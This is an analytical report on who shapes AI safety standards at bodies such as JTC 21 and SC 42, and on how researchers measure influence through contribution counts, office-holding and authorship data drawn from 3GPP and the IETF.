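# Measuring who shapes AI safety standards: methods, findings and limits

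## Standards bodies, AI safety rules and what influence means

A standard is a written, agreed way of doing something, which lets people who never meet do it the same way. Technical standards specify things like the format of a file or the steps of a safety test. Management standards specify how an organisation should run itself, including who is responsible for a risk and what records staff keep. Mueller and Yoo (2025) draw this distinction for AI in *Taking Standards Seriously*, and committees are now writing both kinds of AI standard. One may set out how to test whether a system stays accurate when its inputs change, while another may set out how a company should track the failures of a system it has already sold.

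Most standards come from standards bodies, organisations that exist to write them. A single firm's design can also become a standard through wide use, and Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for computing on its chips. The experts on standards bodies' committees come from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups, and usually somebody other than the standards body pays them. The standards they write can determine what counts as a safe AI system, so it matters who shapes the wording. Most research on that question concerns mobile networks and internet protocols.

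Findings from older standards bodies may carry over to AI only in part, because mobile and internet standards differ somewhat from safety rules. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, sort standards into measurement, performance and compatibility standards. Mobile and internet standards are mostly about compatibility. A phone has to work with a network, for example, and every firm loses if nobody agrees. A safety standard sets a minimum level of performance, and a firm may benefit from a vague or late one.

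### From proposal to publication

The process for writing a standard differs from body to body. At the international bodies ISO and IEC, and at their European counterparts CEN and CENELEC, it usually starts when a national standards body proposes a project and the committee's members vote on whether to take it up. A working group of experts then writes the text. Anyone who submits a document to the group, whether a whole draft or a change to one sentence, is a contributor. The editor holds the working text and writes in the changes the group has agreed, with some room for judgement about wording. The convenor runs the meetings and decides when the group has reached consensus, which means that nobody important keeps up a serious objection, even if not everyone is in favour.

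Experts debate standards in the working group, but countries vote on them. Each national standards body runs a mirror committee, which decides the country's comments and vote. A national delegation then presents that position at the international committee's plenary meetings. A company can therefore seek influence both through an expert in the working group and through a seat on a mirror committee, and a multinational may have seats on several mirror committees.

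Once a European draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC put it out to a public enquiry, which any interested party can answer through a national member. The members then hold a formal vote, which is followed by ratification. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure for AI under which a draft that gets a positive result at enquiry can skip the formal vote. The comments are then held for the next version, so anyone who joins at the enquiry stage is too late to change the first edition. Influence over that edition lies with the people who were in the working group or who could vote the draft down.

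### Where committees write AI safety rules

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, writes international standards. JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, handles European ones. According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 adopts international standards, including SC 42's, where they fit, and writes its own where European law or needs require something different. ETSI, which EU law recognises as a standards organisation alongside CEN and CENELEC, began in telecommunications. Hennessy and Mügge point out in *European standardization in flux* that the engineers' association IEEE has worked on AI standards for longer than any of these bodies, and that the ITU, a United Nations agency, produces more of them. The IETF and W3C maintain the protocols of the internet and the web, which AI systems increasingly use. NIST, a US government agency, publishes guidance such as its AI Risk Management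 Framework, and AI companies write shared practices in their own forums.

| Body | Who may join | Who votes | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Countries, whose national bodies nominate experts | Participating national bodies, one vote each | Member countries, projects and their stages; not experts' employers or working drafts |
| JTC 21 | Experts from national bodies; European interest groups and Commission officials attend without a vote | National bodies, with weighted votes | Work programme and enquiry drafts; not affiliations, minutes or working drafts |
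| IEEE | Individuals or organisations, depending on the project | The ballot group for each standard | Project approvals; minutes and member lists vary by group |
| ETSI | Companies, public bodies, universities and others, for a fee | Members; national bodies on full European Standards | Member list and finished standards; many drafts are for members only |
| ITU | States; companies and universities in lesser classes of membership | States hold the formal vote; most decisions go by consensus | Member list and finished texts; most contributions are for members only |
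| IETF | Anyone | Nobody; chairs judge "rough consensus" | Drafts, mailing lists, minutes, attendance |
| W3C | Organisations, for a fee, and invited experts | Member organisations | Group members, drafts, most discussion |
| NIST | No membership; anyone may comment | Nobody; the agency decides | Drafts and, usually, the comments |
| Industry forums | Firms that the forum admits | Members, under the forum's own rules | Usually the member list and finished papers |

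The last column largely explains where the research is. Outsiders can reconstruct who proposed what at the IETF, who objected and how the group responded, but they cannot even find out who employs the experts at JTC 21. The European Commission explained why in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. JTC 21's documents are on a platform that requires a login, and the only affiliation visible there is the national body that appointed each expert. A code of conduct also forbids participants who pass on what they heard to reveal the others' identities or employers, unless that information is already in official minutes or the others consent. The Commission said that it held no official statistics of its own on who employs the experts.

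Campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory had complained about this secrecy. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on public access to finished harmonised standards but not on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration, but two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), it asked the Commission for more openness.

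A right to join is also less useful to those who lack the time to take part. Standards take years to develop, and the Commission's reply lists duration and cost among the main difficulties for the four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers in European standardisation. EU grants cover most of these organisations' costs, averaging from €366,000 a year for the trade unions' confederation, ETUC, to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. This money has to cover every field they follow, not just AI.

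### How a voluntary standard gains force

Standards are voluntary in themselves, but legislators still rely on them. Hennessy and Mügge summarize the reasons: committees have technical knowledge that lawmakers lack, they can revise a standard more easily than a parliament can amend a law, and politicians are sometimes glad to have a sensitive question settled out of public view.

EU product law explicitly links standards to legislation. The legislation states essential requirements in general terms, and the European Commission asks a European standards body to work out the detail. The Commission then assesses the resulting standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. This makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. Products that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming they meet the law. A company may comply in some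 other way, but then it has to show that its product meets the requirements. The presumption applies only to requirements that the standard covers, which the Commission's 2025 request for AI standards describes as those "covered by those standards or parts thereof".

An international standard on a similar subject is not a substitute. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management-system standard for AI, as a way to meet the AI Act's duty to run a quality management system. It rejected the standard after concluding that "risk" meant something different in the two texts and that the management systems served different aims.

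The European replacement, EN 18286, is so far the only harmonised standard under the AI Act. CEN's public project record, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, so this text seems not to have taken the shortcut. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers how a provider organises itself, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as one part of a broader suite.

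The rest of the suite is late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission made its request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one of August 2025, set in an updated request. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), list the delayed standards among the causes of a heavier burden than expected. The rules for the high-risk uses that the Act lists now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside products that other EU law already regulates apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission had requested no standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind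 chatbots, by October 2026. It points developers of these models to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

Buyers can make a standard binding on their suppliers without legislation. Baron and colleagues write that the US military, Ford and AT&T wanted interchangeable parts from their suppliers, and that such pressure from large customers was one of the two sources of industrial standardisation. A government can do the same for AI by writing a standard into its tenders, and a company can do so by writing one into its contracts. A supplier that then departs from the standard is in breach.

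A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care may look at what the relevant standard recommended. The EU Court of Justice has gone further. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their drafting in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. The Commission reads both rulings narrowly. In its view, until it cites a standard, the drafts and minutes have no legal effect and the public has no such claim to them. On that reading, the public gains a right to see the text only after its content has been settled.

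### Four things that studies measure

"Influence" in this literature covers at least four different quantities, and EN 18286 and its committee can illustrate all of them.

Presence means attending meetings. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported around 200 registrations for JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025. A count like this includes both people who write half a draft and people who never speak. According to the Commission, the environmental coalition ECOS has a representative who follows JTC 21 but seems to take no active part in the technical discussions.

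Activity is what participants do, such as submitting documents, filing comments and sending messages. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. This is a good deal of work, but it could have had a large effect on the text or none.

Office means a formal role, such as convenor or editor. Small Business Standards holds the convenorship of JTC 21's Working Group 2, which is responsible for EN 18286 and the drafts on risk management and conformity assessment. A convenor can shape the agenda but also has to look impartial, and may have to argue less for their employer's position than an ordinary member would.

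The fourth quantity, effect on the text, is influence in the strict sense. An actor has influence to the extent that the adopted standard, or the list of topics the committee took up, differs from what it would have been without that actor. The other three quantities measure opportunity and effort, and they can overstate or understate influence. A company that proposes only what everyone already wants will see every proposal accepted, even though the standard would have read the same without the company. Another company may exert influence by letting it be known that it will fight a certain clause, so that nobody ever proposes the clause and the record contains no document to count.

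Measures of influence can give very different results, as the Commission's role in JTC 21 shows. Seven of its officials attend as observers. They have no vote and, the Commission says, do not take part in drafting, so a count of votes, offices or authored documents would put its influence close to zero. Yet in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and sent back objections to the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also ruled out ISO/IEC 42001. Hennessy and Mügge, who drew on documents, observation at public events and ten research interviews, conclude that it has intervened in AI standards in exceptional ways, above all on fundamental rights. The drafts would very likely be different without the Commission, though a review followed by a redraft does not by itself prove which sentences changed because of it.

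Any study of influence on a standard has to estimate what the text would have been without that influence, because no record of that alternative text exists. Researchers can, for example, compare similar proposals from different sponsors, or find an accident that changed who took part for reasons unrelated to the text. Where neither is possible, they can only ask the people who were there.

### What "balance" means

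Many standards bodies have rules to prevent any one interest from dominating, a goal usually called balance. Baron and colleagues find no generally accepted definition of the term. (Baron's research centre has had funding from Qualcomm, a chip company with a large stake in how standards bodies treat patents, and Contreras has been legal counsel to the IETF.) The oldest version in their account dates from 1898, when the International Association for Testing Materials resolved that its technical committees should be "nearly equally divided between producers and consumers". The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards developers in the United States, traditionally applies a similar test. No single interest category may hold more than a third of the seats on a body that votes on a safety standard, or a majority on other subjects.

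International guidance on balanced representation has loosened. ISO and IEC asked for "balanced representation of interest categories" in their 1994 guide to good practice. In a 2000 decision, the World Trade Organization's committee on technical barriers to trade called for openness to a wide range of interests but did not require balanced representation. When ISO and IEC revised their guide in 2019, they asked for "the opportunity for representation by an appropriate balance of interests". That same year, ISO advised national bodies against quotas because it considered technical sectors too different for a general rule. It still called for safeguards against dominance, and it expected a convenor who saw an imbalance to put out a new call for experts.

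European law takes a similar approach. Regulation 1025/2012, which the Commission has proposed to replace (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*), requires the European standards bodies to encourage the representation and effective participation of small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers, but it doesn't set a share for each group. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted stricter rules, like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with their technical knowledge.

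The same membership list can therefore satisfy one rule and break another. A committee where seven in ten experts come from AI developers fails the 1898 test, but it may well pass the 2019 ISO test if other groups had a fair chance to take part.

### Capture and gaps

Capture is a stronger charge than imbalance. It means that the parties a rule governs have themselves steered it away from its public purpose and towards their own interests. Mueller and Yoo favour using private standards to govern AI, but they list susceptibility to industry capture among the weaknesses of such standards.

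In the same imaginary committee, a draft clause might require providers to keep records of serious incidents for five years, while the published standard requires only one. The membership list might suggest that companies pushed for the change, but privacy regulators may have asked for the shorter period, or a national delegation may have wanted to match an existing law, with the companies indifferent. To establish capture, one would have to show that the clause would have stayed at five years had the companies not acted, and that one year serves the rule's purpose less well. A headcount cannot show either, because the first raises the same problem of measuring influence and the second requires a statement of what the rule was for.

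The purpose of a harmonised standard is at least written down, in the AI Act's requirements and in the Commission's request. The Commission uses a checklist to review drafts, checking, among other things, whether a text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce its tests. An outside analyst could apply the same criteria. SC 42 and IEEE standards often have no statute behind them. In those cases, the analyst must state which public purpose they are judging the standard against, since people will disagree about it.

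A committee with mixed membership can still be captured. One expert who knows the text well can influence it more than twenty who have only skimmed it, and if that expert is a consultant, the client's name may not appear anywhere. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for consultants to disclose their clients for this reason. A lopsided headcount is a reason to examine a committee more closely, but balanced membership is only a weak reason to skip that scrutiny.

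Headcounts are better at identifying gaps than at measuring influence. A gap is either an affected group that is absent from the work or a safety topic that no body is standardising. Finding an absent group requires a list of who is affected and a list of who takes part, with true affiliations, but no theory of what would have happened otherwise. The environmental coalition at JTC 21 is a borderline case because it is listed as a participant but barely takes part in the work. Finding a missing topic requires checking every relevant body. The European programme lacks a Commission request on general-purpose models, but this would be a gap as defined here only if SC 42, IEEE, NIST and the other bodies were not working on the subject either.

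## Counting contributions at 3GPP and the IETF

A membership list shows only who could have shaped a standard, while document counts give a slightly better idea of who did the work. 3GPP is a partnership of seven regional telecommunications bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks. Both it and the IETF make most of their paperwork public, and researchers and market analysts have been counting it for years. If an AI committee opened its records to the same extent, researchers would probably try this method first, and it would have the same faults.

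### What 3GPP records

Companies do most of 3GPP's technical work by submitting documents to its working groups. Baron, Gupta and Roberts (2015) describe the process in *Unpacking 3GPP standards*. A company files a document before a meeting, then presents it there. If another member objects, the company revises and refiles it, sometimes several times. If the group still cannot reach consensus, the chair can call a vote, in which a proposal needs 71% support. Once a specification is about 80% complete and the parent group has approved it, companies can make technical changes only through a change request, a contribution that sets out the exact edit.

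After each meeting, the working group publishes a list with one row per document. Each row usually gives the document's type, the company or companies that filed it, and the outcome. "Approved" means that the group reached consensus in favour, "noted" means that it took the document as information without making a decision, and "not treated" usually means that it ran out of time.

Outsiders have been able to count 3GPP's working documents, though sources disagree on how open these are. *Analysing Internet Standards Data* (Perkins, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes them as generally closed to non-members. But Baron, Gupta and Roberts got the documents from a 3GPP server that they describe as available to anyone interested, and *Understanding Telecom Language Through Large Language Models* (2023) used documents dated 2009 to 2023 from 3GPP's website.

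### The Baron and Gupta dataset

Baron worked at Northwestern University, and the other two worked for Qualcomm, which files many of these documents. They merged the contribution lists from 96% of the working-group meetings between 2005 and 2013 in three of 3GPP's four technical branches. The fourth branch, which maintained older 2G technology, had no such lists.

Most of the work was cleaning the data. Each working group kept its lists in its own format and changed it every year or two. The team found 546 different entries in the document-type column and 28,084 in the decisions column, and sorted each column's entries into six categories. The team also had to standardise company names, since Vodafone alone appeared on the membership lists under at least six names. Baron and Gupta (2018) later published a version under the same title, with a database that also covers chairmanships and votes.

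The 2015 dataset contains 301,316 contributions, and 89% of them name a company as the source. Of the 492 firms that sent somebody to a meeting, nine filed 60% of all contributions and 161 filed none. The ten most active firms' share ranged from 47% in a working group on services to 79% in one on the core network.

Later counts of 5G documents look similar. MacTech (2020) reported a study by the consultancy Strategy Analytics, which found that 13 companies had filed more than 78% of the 5G papers for the first two 5G releases (dated versions of the whole set of specifications), although 3GPP had more than 600 members. A column at PYMNTS put the total from the start of 5G to October 2023 at almost a million contributions, 54% of them from a handful of companies. Analysts using different data and methods agree that a few firms write most of the contributions, and this is about the best-supported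 finding from counting them.

The share of contributions that are approved is harder to measure. Baron, Gupta and Roberts put it at 27% and infer that less than a third of proposals enter the standard. That probably understates how often ideas succeed. The groups sent back another 24% of documents for revision, and a revised version normally returns as a new document, so an idea approved on the third attempt counts as one success and two apparent failures. Leaving out the documents sent back and those with no recorded decision raises the approval rate to 39%. If only approvals, rejections and withdrawals count, it is 79%. All three figures come from the same table, and none of them measures how often ideas succeed, because the lists do not link successive versions of a proposal.

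### Sharing the credit for co-signed documents

Companies often file documents together, so the analyst has to decide who gets the credit. Suppose companies A, B and C file ten documents. A files four alone, and the group approves one. B files two alone, and the group approves both. A, B and C co-sign the other four, and the group approves three.

Full counting gives every signatory one point for each document it signs. A then has eight points, B has six and C has four, out of eighteen. Fractional counting divides each document equally among its signatories, so each company gets a third of a point for every joint document. A then has 5.33 points, B has 3.33 and C has 1.33, out of ten. Counting only approved documents, divided in the same way, gives A two points, B three and C one, out of six.

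| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting, all documents | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| Fractional counting, all documents | 53% | 33% | 13% |
| Fractional counting, approved documents only | 33% | 50% | 17% |

Counting only approved documents, instead of all documents, moves the lead from A to B. Ranking companies by approval rate, the share of the documents they signed that were approved, gives another order, with B at 83%, C at 75% and A at 50%. C ranks above A on this measure even though it filed nothing alone.

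Neither way of sharing credit is clearly right. Full counting rewards a company that lends its name to everything, while fractional counting penalises one that builds coalitions, even though winning over competitors may be how it gains influence. The market-intelligence firm ABI Research, writing in RCR Wireless' *R&D to patents*, says 3GPP gives preference to documents from several companies, so some companies may sign mainly to get a document onto the agenda. The meeting list also doesn't show whether the first company named did nearly all the work or the signatories shared it evenly.

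### Commercial rankings

ABI Research sells counts of 3GPP contributions and patent declarations as part of a research service on mobile standards. Gu Zhang, an ABI analyst, published a ranking in the RCR Wireless article *Huawei, Ericsson, and Nokia are the most active companies contributing to 5G*. The ranking covers the working groups most relevant to phones and other devices, which receive about 80% of all contributions. The last column here is the number of approved documents divided by the total.

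| Company | Contributions | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 43,753 | 15,266 | 35% |
| Ericsson | 36,375 | 11,601 | 32% |
| Nokia | 23,112 | 7,553 | 33% |
| Qualcomm | 18,471 | 5,523 | 30% |
| LG Electronics | 10,139 | 1,396 | 14% |
| OPPO | 6,728 | 818 | 12% |
| Rohde & Schwarz | 2,192 | 1,758 | 80% |
| All companies | 278,894 | 77,759 | 28% |

Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia account for 37% of the contributions and 44% of the approved ones. The company figures in Zhang's full table add up exactly to the total, so ABI may have credited each co-signed document to a single company or counted it several times in the total as well. Zhang does not say which, so readers cannot tell how much the ranking depends on this choice.

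Which company ranks first also depends on what the analyst measures. According to EU Reporter (2020), Strategy Analytics' 2020 study ranked Huawei first for the volume of contributions, Ericsson for chairmanships and Nokia for the share of papers approved.

The firms that sell these measures don't entirely agree about their worth. Zhang writes that counting alone is not enough to identify who leads in 3GPP, and presents it as a first step. In Signals Research Group's *Does the 5G Standards Process Need a Reset?*, the firm's president, Michael Thelander, defended submission counts as a valid measure of leadership. His firm was helping clients measure leadership this way, so it had a stake in the answer.

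### Approval as a filter

Counting only approved documents excludes proposals that had no effect, but it can also credit the wrong company for an idea. Lorenzo Casaccia, a Qualcomm vice president, makes this objection in Qualcomm's *Counting 3GPP contributions — even the “approved” kind — does not measure 5G leadership* (2022). He says a working group settles a feature through hundreds or thousands of small decisions, and marks most of the documents behind them as "noted" or "not treated", even when it adopts their ideas. An editor then gathers the agreed points into a summary, which the group approves. A count of approved documents therefore credits the editor's employer with ideas that may have come from a dozen other companies.

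Casaccia's main evidence is a May 2022 meeting of RAN1, the group responsible for the physical radio link, which was then starting work on a new release. Companies and officials filed 2,586 documents, and the group approved 21 of them: an agenda, a meeting report and 19 letters to other groups. It approved no technical proposals from companies. At a March 2019 meeting, when most of the inventive work on the first 5G release was over, RAN1 approved 103 of 2,348 documents, 96 of which were change requests to existing specifications.

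Qualcomm has a stake in how contributions are measured, because it comes fourth in ABI's ranking by volume and does better on measures of quality. MLex (2026), discussing a LexisNexis report on 5G patents, describes Huawei as ahead on scale and participation in standards and Qualcomm as ahead on average technical influence per patent family. Still, Casaccia's meeting figures come from official records that a competitor could check, and they fit the ABI data. Rohde & Schwarz makes test equipment. Its 80% approval rate probably reflects the kind of document it files more than any power over 5G, since corrections to a test procedure threaten few companies' business.

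An approval rate therefore depends heavily on a group's habits and on the stage it has reached. Comparing companies within the same group, stage and document type removes some of this distortion, but not the problem of the editor's summary. In work on alliances, Leiponen also uses approval for a narrower purpose than ranking companies, which is to study whether partners improve a change request's chances.

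### Trivial and important documents

A simple count gives a corrected term the same weight as a new capability. ABI's article on R&D and patents compares two documents from the same series. One changes a technology's name from "NB-IoT" to "Category NB1", while the other introduces an enhanced way for 4G networks to use unlicensed radio spectrum.

Baron, Gupta and Roberts report that only 1% of the 152,854 change requests in 3GPP's database from 1994 to 2012 are labelled "editorial modification", so the complaint about spelling mistakes seems exaggerated, at least by the official labels. About three quarters are corrections, and only a fifth add a feature or change how one works. Corrections can matter a great deal, since 3GPP's definition of an essential correction includes errors that would make equipment work incorrectly. But they mostly repair a design that the group has already chosen.

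One remedy is to weight each document by its importance. In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *An NLP-Driven Analysis of Technical Contributions and Governance Influence in 5G*, Xu (2025) tried this on change requests for Release 18, 3GPP's first 5G-Advanced release. Xu defined four levels of impact and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to help label examples. Xu then trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, on those examples to classify change requests in bulk.

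Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson ranked highest among companies in the weighted count, and China ranked highest among countries. Chinese and American input came from a broad range of firms, while one or two firms supplied most of the input from each of Finland, Sweden and South Korea. The same three companies led ABI's unweighted count, which suggests that trivial documents do not explain their lead, although the two studies cover different releases and working groups.

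Xu also found that the United States had more influence through roles such as chair than its technical contributions would suggest. Xu reads this as a strategic focus on procedure, and that may be right. However, members elect chairs by secret ballot, and 3GPP's coordinating body has to balance the leadership of the top groups across regions, so a country with a modest share of the documents could hold a larger share of the posts without any strategy.

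Weighting requires the analyst to decide how many small corrections should count as much as one new feature, which cannot be determined from the documents. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels would also learn any consistent error in them. The importance of a change may only become clear later. Qualcomm (2018) argues that an idea in the first release of a new generation matters more than a later one, because subsequent features build on it.

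Another remedy is to count only the documents that concern key specifications. ABI's selection of device-related groups does this only mildly, keeping about 80% of contributions. A stricter selection requires deciding which specifications are key, and the number of change requests is a poor guide. In Baron, Gupta and Roberts' data, the specification with the second-highest number, 2,264, is for testing whether phones conform to the standard. The right selection also changes over time. By ABI's count, groups outside radio technology received 26% of contributions in the first 5G release and 42% during work on Release 18, so an analyst who kept only the radio groups would have missed a growing share of the work.

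### Filing to be counted

Once companies advertise their position in a ranking, they have a reason to file more documents. Casaccia, quoted in *Does the 5G Standards Process Need a Reset?*, said that some firms were splitting submissions to raise their numbers and that others rewarded staff for the number of papers they filed. Fierce Network reported the same complaint. Casaccia declined to name the firms, so there is no way to judge how much this distorted any company's total.

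3GPP's response is better evidence that the problem was real. Since 2017, RAN1 has limited each company to one contribution per agenda item at a meeting, and other working groups later adopted similar rules. Casaccia writes that these rules virtually ended the inflation.

The cap also changes what a count measures. A company can reach the maximum by filing a paper on every agenda item, whatever their quality, but it can file only one paper on an item even if it has ten good ideas about it. A RAN1 total now mainly shows how many topics a company follows. An analyst who compares a firm's output before and after 2017 is comparing counts made under different rules.

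### Early research and patents

Companies often develop a technology long before they bring it to 3GPP. In *Linking 3GPP activities to influence and patents*, published by RCR Wireless, ABI gives the example of carrier aggregation, which combines several bands of radio spectrum into one faster connection. Lucent, Motorola, Nortel and Qualcomm were discussing an early form of it more than twenty years before the article appeared. Nokia has since acquired Lucent and some of Motorola's assets, and a consortium that included Apple and Ericsson bought Nortel's patents. A count of 3GPP documents misses both the early work and the later changes in ownership. An article at RCR Wireless concludes that counts generally understate the work of pioneers and overstate that of companies that join later.

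This objection is strong against using counts to measure invention, as the market rankings tend to do. It is weaker against using them to measure who shaped the text of a standard, because a company can invent something and then play no part in writing the rules for it. Early research still affects the agenda, since a committee can only standardise options that somebody has developed.

Critics also point out that contribution counts do not track standard-essential patents, which a manufacturer must use to follow the standard. According to ABI, radio working groups received about 70% of technical contributions to 5G but 93% of declarations of essential patents. MLex notes that China Mobile and CICT, two Chinese state-backed companies, score well on contributions but lower on the value of their patents.

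The patent figures are themselves unreliable. They come from companies' own declarations, and some analysts count a patent once for each specification it is declared essential to. Qualcomm (2023) gives the example of a patent that its owner had declared essential to 17 specifications. A mismatch between contributions and declared patents doesn't show which of them is closer to influence. The comparison matters even less for a safety standard, because a company can gain a great deal from a weak testing requirement without owning any patents.

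Casaccia proposes taking one feature at a time, establishing who proposed what and when, and comparing the proposals with the final specification. This would deal with most of the objections, including the one about the editor's summary. But each feature takes an expert a long time, and Zhang thinks doing anything similar for a whole database would be difficult. The method needs the early drafts as well as the finished text, so outsiders could not apply it to JTC 21.

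### Authors of internet standards

The IETF publishes its standards and other finished documents as RFCs. Anyone may post a draft, but only some become RFCs. In 2020, contributors submitted 7,547 drafts, probably including many repeat versions, and the IETF produced 309 RFCs. Counting RFC authors therefore avoids part of 3GPP's problem with trivial documents, but it leaves out people whose drafts never became RFCs.

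In *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (2021), McQuistin, Karan and colleagues used the Datatracker, the IETF's administrative database, to find out where RFC authors worked and lived from 2001 to 2020. They counted each author once a year for each employer or location, so somebody who wrote ten RFCs in a year has the same weight as somebody who helped write one.

| Share of RFC authors | 2001 | 2020 |
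|---|---|---|
| North America | 75% | 44% |
| Europe | 17% | 40% |
| Asia | 6% | 14% |
| Ten largest affiliations | 25.6% | 35.4% |
| Academic affiliations | 8.1% | 13.6% |

The authors became more international but also more concentrated among a few employers. Africa and South America each supplied only about 0.5% of authors in 2020. Cisco was the largest employer throughout, with around 12% of authors in 2020. Huawei's share peaked at 9.7% in 2018 and was 7.1% in 2020, by which time Google's had reached 3.8%. Microsoft fell from a peak of 3.3% to 0.7%, and Nokia from 3.6% to 1.7%.

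The IETF's 35% for ten affiliations is a share of people, while the 60% that nine firms filed at 3GPP is a share of documents, so comparing them does not show that the IETF is more open. If a few companies employ the most prolific authors, counting people will make the IETF look less concentrated than counting documents would. This seems to be the case. Perkins (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Internet Engineering Task Force with Computational Methods*, reports that a small number of organisations employ a growing share of the prolific authors. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) cites an analysis in which the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of RFC drafts from 2010 to 2019. The data behind these later works mostly stop around 2020.

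Affiliations are the weakest part of the record. The Datatracker has an affiliation for around 80% of authors and a country for around 70%. In May 2026, Perkins, Castro and colleagues found 282 variants of the name "Huawei" in it. They also warn that a recorded affiliation applies only to one document at one time. For consultants, the affiliation doesn't show who their clients are. McQuistin and colleagues identified consultants by looking for the word "Consultant" in the affiliation, which gave 2% of authors in 2020. The true figure is probably higher, since a consultant can give the name of a firm instead.

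McQuistin and colleagues also asked whether information about an RFC's authors helps predict its success. Companies can ignore an RFC, and many RFCs are never widely used. Nikkhah and colleagues had earlier labelled 251 RFCs from 1983 to 2011 as successfully deployed or not, and the Datatracker had enough information on 155 of them. McQuistin's team added features of the documents, their authors and the related email discussions, and fitted statistical models to see which features were associated with deployment. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their logistic regression scored 0.82, compared with 0.62 for the best model that used only the earlier project's features. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because the team had 177 candidate features for only 155 documents.

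RFCs that replaced an earlier RFC were more likely to be widely used, as were those that other RFCs cited within a year. RFCs that required changes across the whole internet were less likely to be. Most author characteristics made no statistically significant difference, including whether an author worked for Cisco, Huawei or Ericsson. RFCs with an author in Asia were less likely to be widely used, but this result was only borderline significant, and just 17 of the labelled RFCs had such an author.

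This is weak evidence that the author's employer does not matter. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that having a Cisco author raises the odds of deployment by more than half and having a Huawei author cuts them by three quarters. With so few documents, chance could easily produce estimates that large, but the effects could also be real. The model also covers only finished RFCs. A company that gets its draft through the working group while a rival's expires has already had its main effect by then, and McQuistin and colleagues leave that earlier stage for future work.

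## Chairs, convenors and editors

The chairs of an IETF working group decide when a draft becomes an official group document, so a draft's progress depends partly on them. Contribution counts miss most of this power because a chair can, for example, leave a proposal until the last ten minutes of a meeting without filing any document. Researchers have therefore also studied who holds office and how they got it.

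### What each office can do

*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2023) compares the rules for chairs at the ITU, 3GPP, IEEE and the IETF. At all four, the chair has a large say in whether the group has reached consensus. If three of forty experts object to a clause, one chair might note the objections and declare consensus, while another might ask the group to keep talking, which can lead to the clause being dropped if a deadline is close.

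Chairs' other powers differ by body. A 3GPP chair words the question that members vote on. An ITU chair can rule on motions and suspend a meeting. At IEEE, the chair determines who takes part in the working group and has almost sole control over distributing the draft. IETF chairs can choose the base text by adopting one draft over its rivals. This gives the draft's sponsor an advantage, because others then need the group's agreement to change the text, and the sponsor can block a change by withholding its own.

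ISO and IEC divide these tasks among the convenor of each working group, the chair of the whole committee, and a secretariat, which one country's national body provides to organise the committee's work.

Editors have more say over how a decision is worded than over what the group decides. A group might agree, for example, that providers should retest an AI system after significant changes. The editor then has to define "significant" and choose between "shall", which marks a requirement in an ISO standard, and "should", which marks a recommendation. Members can object to the wording, but only if they notice it, and few people check every line of a long draft.

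Control over the wording of a safety standard can be worth a lot of money. In the early 1970s, the chairman of a boiler subcommittee at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers helped a manufacturer draft a question about the society's safety code, then wrote the society's answer. The manufacturer used that answer to suggest that a competitor's device was unsafe. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law. Baron and Kanevskaia cite such rulings to explain why a standards body may be held responsible for what its chairs do.

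### The rules that restrain chairs

All four bodies expect chairs to put their employer's interests aside. Their other restraints on chairs vary more, according to the rules Baron and Kanevskaia reviewed.

| Body | Who chooses the chair | Limit on terms | Other restraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU study groups | The standardisation assembly, from members' nominees | Two terms | Posts spread across regions |
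| 3GPP | The working group, by secret ballot if several people stand | Two terms of two years, with exceptions | Chair and vice-chair normally from different regions and corporate groups; 30% of the group can request a dismissal vote |
| IEEE | A standards committee, or the working group with its sponsor's approval | No general limit | Chairs should not make motions |
| IETF | Area directors, who each oversee one field of work | No fixed term | Participants can appeal to higher bodies |

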